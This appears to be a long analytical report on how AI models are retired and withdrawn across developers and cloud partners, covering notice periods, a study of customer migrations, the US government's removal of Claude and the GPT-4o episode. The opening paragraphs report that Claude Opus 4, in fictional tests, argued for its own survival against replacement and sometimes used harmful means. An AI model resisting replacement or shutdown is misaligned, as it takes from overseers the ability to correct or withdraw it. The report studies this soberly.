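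Besides the costs to users and researchers, Anthropic gives two reasons that concern the models themselves, one of which is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic trains its models to respond better to such situations and hopes that a gentler form of retirement will also give them less reason to resist.

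Anthropic's last reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Before retiring a model, Anthropic therefore interviews it about its development and use, and stores the record with the model's weights. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who would miss it, and Anthropic published a guidance page for them. Opus 3 asked for somewhere to share its thoughts, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Anthropic does not promise to act on what a model asks for.

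The safety argument for keeping a retired model's weights is plausible but unproven. A model that resists replacement because it expects to be erased has less reason to resist if it believes the company's promise to keep its weights. A model that wants to go on influencing the world would still have reason to resist, because it could not influence anything while in storage. Anthropic's announcement reports no test of whether the commitment changes how its models behave.

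Anthropic's promise has no exception for models that turn out to be dangerous, so destroying a public model would break the promise even after an emergency.

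## Why partners keep a model running after its developer stops

The company whose chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost access to the model on November 30, 2026 only because it bought the model from Anthropic. Amazon Bedrock still runs it. The company could hardly have switched to Bedrock, though, because AWS closed Sonnet 4.5 to new customers there on October 8, eight days after Anthropic announced the retirement.

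### One model, several dates

A model that several companies sell usually has several retirement dates. The table compares the developer's date with the dates on other platforms. The Bedrock dates come from AWS's current list and its May 2026 list, which includes models AWS has since removed. The Google Cloud dates come from Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations*, the Azure dates from schedules Microsoft published in mid-2026, and the Copilot dates from GitHub's notices to users. A plus sign means the other platform planned to keep the model longer than its developer did.

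| Model | Developer's own date | Other platform | Date there | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Jul 21, 2025 | Bedrock, seven regions | Jul 30, 2026 | +374 |
| | | Bedrock, Canada | Nov 27, 2026 | +494 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Jan 5, 2026 | Google Cloud | Aug 1, 2025 | −157 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Feb 19, 2026 | Bedrock | Jun 19, 2026 | +120 |
| | | Google Cloud | Jul 5, 2026 | +136 |
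| Claude 3 Haiku | Apr 20, 2026 | Google Cloud | Aug 23, 2026 | +125 |
| | | Bedrock, eleven regions | Sep 10, 2026 | +143 |
| | | Bedrock, Canada | Nov 27, 2026 | +221 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Jun 15, 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Oct 23, 2025 | −235 |
| | | Bedrock | May 31, 2026 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jun 15, 2026 | GitHub Copilot | May 6, 2026 | −40 |
| | | Bedrock | Oct 14, 2026 | +121 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Feb 17, 2026 | −169 |
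| | | Bedrock | Jan 8, 2027 | +156 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nov 30, 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Sep 1, 2026 | −90 |
| | | Bedrock | Apr 8, 2027 | +129 |
| GPT-5 | Dec 11, 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Feb 17, 2026 | −297 |
| | | Azure | Feb 6, 2027 | +57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Jan 14, 2027 | GitHub Copilot | Jun 1, 2026 | −227 |
| | | Azure | Oct 14, 2026 | −92 |
| | | Azure Government | Oct 14, 2027 | +273 |

Claude Opus 4.1 will take 325 days to disappear from all the platforms in the table. GitHub removed it from Copilot in February 2026, Anthropic retired it in August, and Bedrock will run it until January 2027.

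Some of these are planned dates, and the companies may have changed them. Google Cloud scheduled Haiku 3.5 to shut down on July 5, 2026, but in November Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* still listed it as deprecated, Anthropic's term for a model that still works. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 had the same label months after Anthropic retired them on its own platforms. Either Google was still running all four or Anthropic had not updated its list.

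AWS may have first planned to stop offering Claude 3 Sonnet on Bedrock when Anthropic retired it, on July 21, 2025, and then given its customers another year. The model's listed end date was that same day, but by May 2026 AWS gave the end date in Northern Virginia as July 30, 2026. The later date could explain why the developer quiver still got a reply from the model in that region 100 days after July 21, 2025, which had looked like a slow removal.

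### Where the extra days come from

Anthropic now gives about 60 days' notice before retiring a model, while its partners AWS and Google Cloud usually give six months. A partner may also start its notice period later than Anthropic does. The gap between the two retirement dates is therefore the difference between the notice periods plus any delay in the partner's start.

Anthropic and AWS both started their notice periods for Sonnet 4 on April 14, 2026. Anthropic gave 62 days and AWS gave 183, so the model stays available on Bedrock for 121 days after Anthropic retires it.

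| Model and platform | Partner's delay in starting | Partner's notice | Anthropic's notice | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, Bedrock | 0 | 183 | 62 | +121 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Bedrock | 8 | 182 | 61 | +129 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Bedrock (eleven regions) | 19 | 184 | 60 | +143 |
| Opus 4.1, Bedrock | 33 | 184 | 61 | +156 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Google Cloud | 4 | 181 | 60 | +125 |
| Sonnet 3.7, Google Cloud | 14 | 181 | 114 | +81 |
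| Opus 4, Bedrock | −195 | 242 | 62 | −15 |
| Opus 3, Google Cloud | 0 | 32 | 189 | −157 |

The first six gaps come mostly from the difference between a six-month notice period and a shorter one, not from how hard it is to switch a model off. Anthropic contributed to them by shortening its notice. In 2025 it gave 181 days for Claude 2 and Sonnet 3. If it had done the same for Sonnet 4, the model would have ended on the two platforms within days of each other.

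Opus 4 left Bedrock before Anthropic retired it because AWS started the retirement process more than six months earlier than Anthropic did. AWS put the model into its legacy period on October 1, 2025. The usual six months would have ended on April 1, 2026, less than a year after the May 2025 date in the model's name. AWS had promised to keep every model on Bedrock for at least 12 months, which is probably why it gave Opus 4 a legacy period of eight months.

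These promises are part of what the cloud companies sell. A bank that builds on Bedrock can plan around a year of service and six months' warning, whichever developer made the model. Microsoft advertises its longer support. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) wrote on Microsoft's blog that customers could keep training their own versions of these models "only on Microsoft Foundry", and that hundreds of customers were using such versions.

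### The developer's part in the delay

Partners set their own retirement dates, but on Bedrock the developer has some influence over them. Under AWS's policy for models launched before September 7, 2026, the "model provider" moves a model into the legacy state, and AWS then tells customers. For models with end dates after February 1, 2026, customers pay the usual price for at least the first three months of the legacy period. Public extended access follows for at least another three months. The developer chooses when it starts and sets its price, which may be higher.

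Sonnet 4 entered extended access on Bedrock on July 14, 2026, a month after Anthropic stopped selling it directly. Sonnet 4.5 will enter it on January 8, 2027. Anthropic can therefore earn a higher price on Bedrock for a model it no longer offers on its own API, so it is unlikely to object. AWS says the private arrangements that let some customers keep using a model after its end date are also between the customer and the developer.

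AWS seems to make some retirement decisions itself, though. On September 30, 2026, it moved 26 models from nine developers, including Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Google, into the legacy state and gave them all the same end date of March 30, 2027. The nine companies are unlikely to have chosen the same date independently.

AWS does not always keep to its six months either. In October 2026 it put several old Claude models into the legacy state in a few regions, including Mumbai, Singapore, São Paulo and Canada, and ended them 31 to 43 days later. It moved them into extended access on the day the legacy period began, although it promises three months at the ordinary price first. Long before this, AWS had ended most of these models in larger regions or scheduled their end there, so it may have thought customers had had enough warning.

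### Platforms that stop first

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, Azure, and sets a retirement date for each one at launch, normally 18 months later. After 12 months, the model closes to new customers. Microsoft emails existing customers at least 60 days before retirement. It waits until 90 to 120 days before retirement to name a replacement, in case a better model appears.

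OpenAI decides when to retire a model long after launch, so the gap between its retirement date and Azure's depends on whether it keeps the model for more or less than 18 months. GPT-4.1 came out on April 14, 2025, and Azure was due to retire it 18 months later, on October 14, 2026. That same day, OpenAI announced that it would keep the model on its own API for three more months. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and will be available for 18 months on Azure and about 16 months from OpenAI.

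Microsoft has shortened the life of newer models, and its June 2026 schedule gives OpenAI models released since December 2025 about 12 months. GPT-5.2 was due to leave Azure on December 12, 2026. OpenAI had not announced a retirement for it by late November, and under its six-month rule it could not retire the model before late May 2027 without using its exception for safety or compliance.

GPT-4.1 also has an odd retirement date on Azure Government. Microsoft says it sets retirement dates there to match the ordinary cloud, and extends them if a replacement arrives too late to allow 30 days of overlap. Under that rule GPT-4.1 would have retired in October or November 2026, but Microsoft lists October 14, 2027, exactly a year after the ordinary cloud's date. GPT-4.1 is also the listed replacement there for a version of GPT-4o that retires on October 1, 2026. If GPT-4.1 had retired on October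 14, 2026, agencies that switched to it when GPT-4o retired would have had to move again 13 days later, which is perhaps why Microsoft gave it another year. The date could also be a mistake.

GitHub removes models from Copilot sooner than anyone else in the table. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of select Copilot models from Claude, OpenAI, and Gemini* (2025) gave 30 days' notice for Opus 4, and its *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave 25 days. GitHub says it regularly replaces older models to keep Copilot fast and good. Copilot users can choose another model, although administrators at some companies have to permit the replacement first.

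Short notice can make GitHub's advice on replacement models go out of date. When GitHub dropped Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from Copilot on September 1, 2026, it suggested Opus 4.7 as one of the alternatives. Two days later, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Opus 4.7 on October 2. Anthropic does not expect to retire that model before April 16, 2027.

GitHub also removed Sonnet 4.6 from Copilot on September 1, but let individual subscribers who had paid for a year keep it so that they would still have a Sonnet model. GitHub (2026) postponed the removal of Sonnet 4 from May 1 to May 6, and in February it cancelled the retirement of a Google model and corrected the notice two days after the planned date.

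T-Systems, a German IT services company, also resells models from several developers. Its *Scheduled for Retirement* gave November 30, 2026 as the end date for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, at least six months before Anthropic expects to retire any of them. All three had successors by then. After a model ends, T-Systems returns an error that names its replacement, which is more helpful than Anthropic's 404 error with no further detail.

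Google Cloud may also start stopping earlier than Anthropic. Google Cloud publishes earliest retirement dates for the Claude models it runs. For Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 they are the same as Anthropic's. For most of the newer models, Google commits to about half as long:

| Model | Earliest date at Anthropic | Earliest date on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2027 | Jun 8, 2027 |
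| Claude Sonnet 5 | Jun 30, 2027 | Dec 24, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 24, 2027 | Jan 24, 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2027 | Mar 1, 2027 |

Google may well keep these models longer than it has promised.

### Who runs the endpoint

In all of these cases, the company that runs the endpoint sets the date for shutting it down. That is why Anthropic's list of retirement dates now separates platforms run by the developer from those run by partners.

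Google Cloud sells Claude in both forms, and software written for one needs a different client, and sometimes different model names, to work with the other. In the Google-managed version, Google also sets the usage limits, bills customers and governs how their data is handled. Anthropic recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of their own logs so they can investigate misuse. A developer that doesn't run the endpoint probably sees less of how people use its model there, which could make it slower to notice a danger.

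Microsoft's Foundry catalogue includes both kinds, because Anthropic runs the Claude models in it. Microsoft's June schedule gave October 19, 2026 as the retirement date for Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, while Anthropic, whose dates apply on Foundry, set a different date for each. A customer who relied on Microsoft's date for Opus 4.1 would have expected 75 more days than Anthropic gave. An outsider checking whether a model had been withdrawn from every platform would have to look up the dates for each one, and could find two different dates for the same platform.

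### Bedrock's newer terms

Under its new rules for models that launch on Bedrock from September 7, 2026, AWS no longer promises 12 months for every model. Each model's page lists its own terms, which can include a date before which AWS will not end the model and a legacy period, which is six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic promises 60 days, so if both companies announced the retirement of a model with a 45-day period on the same day, Bedrock could stop offering it 15 days before Anthropic does.

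The terms for OpenAI's models on Bedrock vary by model. AWS promises in *GPT-5.6 Sol* to keep that model until at least July 13, 2027, a year after its Bedrock launch, and in *GPT-6 Astra* to keep that one until at least September 8, 2027, also a year after launch. Both models have legacy periods of at least six months. GPT-6.1 Sol has no minimum date on Bedrock, and AWS follows OpenAI's terms for it, including the safety exception.

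In an ordinary retirement, a GPT-6.1 Sol customer would notice little difference, because OpenAI also promises six months' notice for released models. The model should leave Bedrock and OpenAI's API at about the same time, without the four- or five-month gap that Claude users are used to. The safety exception could matter more. If OpenAI retired GPT-6.1 Sol early because it was dangerous, the terms on Bedrock would let AWS do the same without breaking a promise to its customers.

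OpenAI and AWS have not explained why they treat this model differently. OpenAI may want one timetable for all its customers, or it may want to be able to withdraw a strong model everywhere at once for safety. GPT-6 Astra is evidence against the safety explanation, because OpenAI calls it the more capable of the two and AWS sells it on ordinary Bedrock terms.

### Whether a partner would act on an urgent request

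Bedrock kept Sonnet 4 for 121 days after Anthropic stopped because AWS had scheduled a later retirement date. Anthropic and AWS announced their dates on the same day, and both kept to them. Anthropic also had the right to set a higher price for the last three months. The cross-platform table therefore doesn't measure how quickly a partner would respond to a request to withdraw a dangerous model.

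Partners have also moved faster when they chose to. AWS gave as little as 31 days' notice for its October removals. Google Cloud ended Opus 3 with 32 days' notice, five months before Anthropic did. A partner that will set aside its own six-month rule to remove old models could presumably do the same for a dangerous one.

A partner's schedule does not guarantee that a model will stay available. In June 2026, Amazon revoked access to Fable 5, although its general policy at the time promised every model at least a year on Bedrock. Google Cloud seems to have withdrawn the model as well, despite committing to run it until at least June 2027. When it announced Claude Sonnet 5 on its developer forum, it added that Fable 5 "will also be returning soon".

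In that case, a government order backed the withdrawal. A developer that asked a partner to stop a model on its own judgement could rely only on its word and whatever their contract allowed, and those contracts are private. The only safety exception in AWS's two published lifecycle policies is the one for GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft has kept the right to retire a model in an emergency, but the decision is Microsoft's. A partner that agreed to the developer's request would be breaking a public promise to its own customers because another company said it was necessary. It might reasonably ask for evidence first, and the model would keep running while the two companies discussed it.

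Because partners follow their own timetables, a developer can't finish a withdrawal alone. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, it stopped serving the model itself, but Bedrock kept it available in 23 regions. In an emergency, someone at Anthropic would have to reach someone at Amazon and someone at Google. The delays above, from 0 to 33 days, reflect when each company chose to start a notice period, not how long those calls would take. For Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, a partner started its notice period on the day of Anthropic's announcement, so the companies had almost certainly talked beforehand.

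## What customers do when a model disappears

Developers give notice so that customers can switch to another model before the old one stops. The harm from skipping the notice depends on how many customers use it to switch. Kim's study of public code, the most detailed evidence on small customers, suggests that most of them don't. For large institutions, the best evidence comes from the US government's removal of Claude, which President Trump ordered in February 2026.

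### Kim's study of public code

GitHub hosts the code of millions of software projects and records every change, called a commit, with a short message from the programmer. Kim searched messages from 2024 to September 2026 for the names of retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models alongside words such as "deprecated", "migrate" and "shutdown". The search returned 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects.

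Kim then matched the commits to the developers' published retirement dates and kept those that moved a project away from a retired model. This removed many commits in which a project adopted the model instead, such as a move from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google later retired too. Of the 5,139 commits left, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down, and Kim used only these to measure timing.

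Automatic matching makes mistakes, so two graduate researchers in Kim's group independently read the same 300 commits. They agreed that only 62% replaced a retired model. Many of the others just updated a list of models or a page of documentation. These false matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so customers appeared to switch earlier than they did. In the raw data, 72% of the commits came after the shutdown date. Kim's correction for the false matches raised this estimate to 82% (confidence interval 79% to 84%).

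The median replacement came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the changes came late both the first time and afterwards, although fixes for later retirements arrived sooner after the shutdown.

A late replacement doesn't always mean that an application broke, since some applications had probably stopped using the model before it shut down or had no users at the time. Of the genuine late changes in the sample, the two researchers classed 40% as repairs to something that had failed, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as only tidying a list of models. If 82% of replacements were late and 40% of those were repairs, about a third of all replacements fixed something that the shutdown had broken.

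The search could find only projects that replaced the old model and whose programmers named it in their messages. One search term, "model_not_found", comes from an error message, so the sample may over-represent projects that learned of the retirement when something failed. GitHub also limits search results, so the data for the busiest months is incomplete.

Kim's percentages describe small customers better than large ones, because Kim could see only public code and firms such as banks and airlines keep theirs private. A large firm probably has a contact at the developer and staff who watch retirement dates, but it may also need longer to test and approve a replacement.

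### Whether longer notice helps

Customers were most often late in replacing Anthropic's models, which the company retired with 60 to 114 days' notice. An estimated 89% of those replacements came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI's models and 64% for Google's. The lowest share, 13%, was for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building assistants that remember their conversations, which OpenAI closed in August 2026 after a year's notice. The table gives Kim's figures for individual retirements, including 14% for the Assistants API.

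| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 114 | 98% |
| DALL·E 2 and 3 | 179 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 183 | 97% |
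| GPT-4o Realtime Preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim used a regression to estimate the odds of a late change, meaning the number of late changes for each one made in time. These odds fall by roughly three quarters each time the notice period becomes about 2.7 times longer.

Suppose that 89% of small customers given 60 days' notice switch after the model is gone, which is about eight late for each one in time. Under Kim's estimate, doubling the notice to 120 days would cut that ratio to about three to one, so 76% would switch late. With 180 days' notice, 64% would still switch late.

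The estimate is less certain than it looks, because the regression treats every commit as a separate observation even though all the commits about one retirement had the same notice period. The comparison therefore rests on thirteen retirements, and across them the link between notice and lateness fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the table, customers given six months' notice did only a little better than those given 60 days, and customers were as late to replace GPT-4 Vision Preview, with 183 days' notice, as Haiku 3.5, with 62.

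Much of the apparent benefit of long notice comes from the Assistants API, which was an unusual case. Leaving it required customers to rewrite code, not just change a model's name, and Kim suggests that this may itself have encouraged them to plan ahead. By the arithmetic above, a year's notice would leave about 41% of changes late, three times the actual share. Longer notice probably helps, but the study can't separate its effect from the effects of the kind of work each retirement required or of differences between the developers' customers.

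A firm shutdown date also matters. In the week after Anthropic shut down Haiku 3.5, Haiku 3 and Opus 4.1, programmers made fixes at 25 times the weekly rate of the previous eight weeks. The rate about doubled after OpenAI closed the Assistants API, and rose by about 30% after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, having earlier postponed the date. Customers moved off the Google model at a nearly constant 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July 2026, and neither the postponement nor the shutdown on June 1 made much difference. Kim could not tell whether this was because Google had switched the model off gradually or because the projects in the sample depended on it less.

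Only 8% of the changes that named a replacement moved to another company's model, and another 16% added a second company's model beside the first. Most customers took the successor that the developer recommended. Kim concludes that a developer would lose few customers by giving longer notice. The same figure means that it would lose few by giving short notice, which may be why Anthropic now gives little more than its minimum.

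### How applications fail

Most replacements required only small code changes. The median change added six lines of code in applications that only send a prompt and show the answer, 63 in agents, 155 in applications that search stored documents, and 693 in those with a fine-tuned model.

Programmers usually wrote the model's name directly into the program. About 94% of the replacements edited source code, and 6% changed only a settings file or documentation. A quarter of the replacements changed the name in three or more files. A programmer who keeps the name in one setting can switch in a minute, but most of these projects needed someone to find each mention, edit it and publish a new version.

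Changing the model name does not always restore service. Some newer models reject settings that older ones accepted, such as the limit on answer length, so the first request after the change fails with a different error. Few projects checked whether the new model worked as well: only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned any evaluation.

Many failures were obvious because the application returned a 404 error and a feature stopped. A silent failure, in which the program caught the error and carried on, was reported in about 8% of the genuine replacements. One application turned the error into an apologetic chat message. Another, which identified dogs from photographs, "always returned 'Golden Retriever'". Users have no way to tell that such answers did not come from a model. A third application failed unnoticed for weeks after the Gemini 2.0 Flash shutdown.

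Some applications reach model developers through a software layer that can direct requests to different models. This is the closest thing to a fallback arrangement in Kim's data. Only 3% of the replacements were in projects that already had such a layer, and another 4% were in projects that added one while replacing the model. Repairs were simpler in projects that already had a layer than in those that added one, but 70% of the projects that already had one were still late. Unless the layer switches models automatically, someone still has to notice the retirement and choose a new model.

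### What skipping the notice would cost small customers

If nine in ten small customers ignore a 60-day notice, most of them would lose only two months of service if the notice were dropped. Their applications would fail either way and need the same repair. Dropping the notice would mainly hurt the minority who would have switched in time. This supports the view that notice is largely a courtesy, at least for small customers.

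A halt could still hurt more customers than a retirement does. Many customers upgrade to a newer model before a developer retires their old one, and Kim's sample would miss those whose commit messages did not name the old model. Halting a current flagship would affect all its users at once. Customers in Kim's study also had a newer model to switch to. If a developer withdrew its newest model, customers might have to go back to an older one that did not accept the same settings or could not do the task.

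Only 9% of the late fixes came within a week of shutdown, and 27% within a month. If a developer withdrew a model and brought it back two weeks later, the maintainers of most small projects that depended on it would probably not have changed their code. Their applications would return errors for two weeks and then start working again.

The people most at risk are those who rely on an application without knowing that it has failed. A chatbot that shows an error when its model is halted is a nuisance, but a program that keeps giving a constant or empty answer could mislead people until someone checks. Kim also found programmers who learned of a retirement from a 404 error, and points out that a warning email doesn't help if it goes to a contractor who set up the account and has since left. Kim recommends putting retirement warnings in the model's replies to software so that they reach the running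 program. An emergency halt would leave no time for warnings, so the error message would have to explain what had happened.

### Researchers who need the exact model

Researchers who want to repeat a published experiment cannot simply switch models, because they need the one used in the original. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, had an AI model read the abstracts of more than 60,000 biomedical articles and identify the language models used in the research. They kept 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models, in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

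The share is probably higher now, because Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, the second most common model in their data, as having no retirement date. OpenAI has since announced that it will remove the model from its API in January 2027. Their study used a version of GPT-4o to read the abstracts, so repeating it exactly will also become harder.

An emergency halt would make the experiments in the same papers impossible to repeat, only sooner than a planned retirement would. Researchers may also have the greatest need for a dangerous model after its withdrawal, because someone has to work out what went wrong. The developer would have to keep the weights and let outside researchers use them, but would not have to restore public access.

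### The US government's removal of Claude

Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of government systems, but let the Pentagon keep using its services for up to six more months.

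PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that the six months were for the Pentagon, because Claude was already built into military platforms, while most agencies had to stop at once. Many civilian agencies stopped within days. On March 2, the Departments of State, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services told their staff to stop using Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). GSA, which handles purchasing for much of the government, removed Anthropic from its main list of suppliers and from a site where agencies try out AI models.

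How easily an agency managed depended on what it used Claude for and whether it had another model ready. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes several cases:

- About 100 Treasury engineers wrote code with Claude. A spokesman said they had moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google.
- The State Department's internal chatbot, which thousands of staff use, already ran on several models, so officials could take Claude out of it.
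- The Office of Personnel Management had only begun testing Claude and stopped shortly after the announcement.
- NASA had one chatbot on Claude and another planned, and it was not clear that either had an alternative. The agency planned to use the six months.
- Health and Human Services switched off staff access at once, but told its divisions only to look for other systems that depended on Claude, "not on implementing changes now".

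The replacements were not always as good. The State Department's chatbot fell back to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called outdated.

Agencies did not always know where they were using Claude, as the health department's caution reflects, and a customer would face the same problem in a halt. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude to investigate cybersecurity incidents through a product from Andesite AI, which reached the model through Amazon Bedrock. FedScoop looked at 20 agencies' public lists of their AI systems and found Claude or Anthropic on about half, but thought the real number was almost certainly higher.

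The civilian ban lasted less than a month. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that federal judge Rita Lin put the president's order on hold on March 26. Federal workers regained access to Claude with their old conversations intact, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'*. The agencies could restore access quickly because they had switched it off without deleting anything. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that by September the Energy Department's head of IT had said "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission had placed two new orders.

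### The Pentagon's slower exit

The Pentagon depended on Claude far more heavily. When the ban began, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the military's classified systems, and the US military was using Claude in the war on Iran, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The systems that used Claude included Maven, which the defence software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon to sort and analyse intelligence.

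In a memo on March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions with no workable alternative. She told officials to start with systems that support nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

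The deadline then slipped. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27 and the March memo's 180 days on September 2, but in April Davies sent out an almost identical memo that restarted the count and moved the date to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that the Air Force then took seven weeks to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory told some contractors earlier, but it didn't send them a formal notice until July 9, another seven weeks later, when more than half of the 180 days had passed.

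Contractors then had to find Claude inside products they had bought from other companies, which might not disclose what models they used. Ten start-ups backed by one investment fund had acted much sooner. They stopped using Claude for defence work within days and began replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a different model was simple. But the new model still had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network, and staff had to individually disconnect each tool that used Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, worried that staff, who had learned what kinds of mistakes Claude makes, might keep checking for those while the new model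 made different ones.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, said on September 10 that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". The article also quotes Michael calling the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake. A federal appeals court let the blacklisting stand on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In early October, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because Claude was in so many systems.

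*Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the replacement had no operational impact. Sankar also said that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so Palantir had a reason to describe the change as painless. These reports include no independent account of the effects.

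The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude, but it may not have needed that long to cope without it. Claude kept working while officials wrote memos, tested other models and argued in court, so nobody had to hurry, and much of the delay was paperwork. If Anthropic had cut the Pentagon off in a day, the military would have lost the only language model on its classified systems in the middle of a war. By October it had models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so suddenly losing any one of them would probably do less damage.

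The case still suggests that customers' dependence slows a withdrawal and that the most important customers win exceptions. Davies's March memo called Claude an unacceptable supply chain risk for all the department's systems, but the department kept using it for months because it was useful and hard to remove. The case is weaker evidence about a model that officials truly feared, because the government may not have feared this one. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model during the ban, and in August Judge Lin cited that use in finding that the government's stated security concerns were not earnest.

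## The removal and return of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

The Pentagon could take seven months to drop Claude because its own officials set the deadline and could move it. ChatGPT users don't control which models it offers, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o on August 7, 2025 without warning them. They objected so strongly that about a day later OpenAI promised to bring the model back. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and did not reverse the decision.

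GPT-4o came out on May 13, 2024, and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu calculates that no other model, apart from the original, has been the default for so long. Many people had never chosen GPT-4o and used it because it was the default.

### Five days in August 2025

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Its release notes for August 7 listed eight models that it would retire from ChatGPT: GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and its "mini" version, and four reasoning models from the o3 and o4-mini families. The software developer Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. People lost the older models as soon as GPT-5 reached their account, and their conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5.

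OpenAI presented the removal of GPT-4o as a simplification. ChatGPT had offered a menu of models with confusing names, and many people stayed with the default and missed a year of improvements. GPT-5 would instead send each question to a version that suited it. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, which annoyed people who would miss the model.

Shortly before noon Pacific time on August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". In a longer post that day, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman admitted that the launch had been bumpier than OpenAI had hoped. He said that the part of GPT-5 that chose between versions had been broken for some of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".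 The protest therefore had at least two causes, since some people missed GPT-4o and others were comparing it with a GPT-5 that was not working properly.

Subscribers at first had to turn on a setting to see GPT-4o. On August 12 Altman announced that it was back in the menu by default for all paying users, including businesses and universities, and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it. VentureBeat reported that another setting brought back GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4.5 returned only for the $200-a-month Pro plan, because it needed a lot of computing power. Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

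OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back to ChatGPT quickly because it had never stopped selling the model through its API. Restoring it mostly meant connecting the app to a model that was already running. While GPT-4o was missing from ChatGPT, people could have kept using it through another company's chat app that ran on the API, and Willison thought a small number might do so. An emergency halt would have to cut off API access too.

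The episode is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI could have cut GPT-4o off. On August 8 Altman wrote that the rollout of GPT-5 was "taking a bit longer" than planned, so some accounts presumably still had the old models a day after OpenAI began removing them. The removal took as long as the rollout of GPT-5 to ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. OpenAI could probably have blocked GPT-4o sooner if it had been willing to leave people without a replacement.

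### What the protesters said

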